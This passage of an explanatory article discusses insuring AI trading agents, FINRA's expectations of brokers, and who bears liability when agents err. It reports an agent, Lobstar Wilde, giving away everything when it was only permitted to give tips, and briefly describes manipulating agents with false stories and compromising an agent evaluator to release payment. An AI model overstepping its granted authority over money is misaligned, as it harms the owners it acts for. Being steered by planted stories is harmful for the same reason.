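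Many claims may also arrive at the same time. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident on the same day, but one false headline can mislead hundreds of agents within minutes. In the simulated flash crash, the 400 owners lost about $1,560 each. If one underwriter had fully insured them all, it would have owed about $624,000 at once.

Insurance could attract attacks. An owner could feed a false story to their own insured agent, profit from the opposite trade through another account, and claim the agent's loss. The evaluator is another target. *SoK* warns that in a similar system for trade between agents, where one agent judges another's work, a compromised evaluator could release payment for failed work.

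Hua and colleagues recognize much of this problem. They think the main obstacle is pricing the risk rather than moving the money, and they call for tests of rare, severe failures and for research on strategic behavior. An underwriter could reduce its exposure by insuring only agents with fixed trading limits, or by excluding trades based on a single unverified story. Excluding those trades would keep premiums down but leave the customer uninsured against one of the attacks that have worked best in tests.

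### What regulators expect of brokers

In December 2025, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, included a separate section on generative AI in its annual oversight report for the first time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that FINRA warned brokers to develop procedures specifically for hallucinations and to scrutinize agents that may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

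Lobstar Wilde's transfer fits that description, since the agent had permission to give tips but not to give away everything. FINRA's warning is about supervision and doesn't require brokers to repay customers. It came about five months before Robinhood allowed outside agents. It isn't clear how closely a broker must scrutinize an agent that the customer chose and connected, and Robinhood's terms disclaim any supervision of such agents.

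Finder reports that members of Congress have also begun asking about the risks of agents acting before anyone can stop them. Chandler Fang, the founder of t54.ai, who co-wrote the ARS proposal, told Lichtenberg that the financial system currently has no way to handle an agent's transactions except to pass all liability back to a person. The brokers' terms likewise pass it to the customer.
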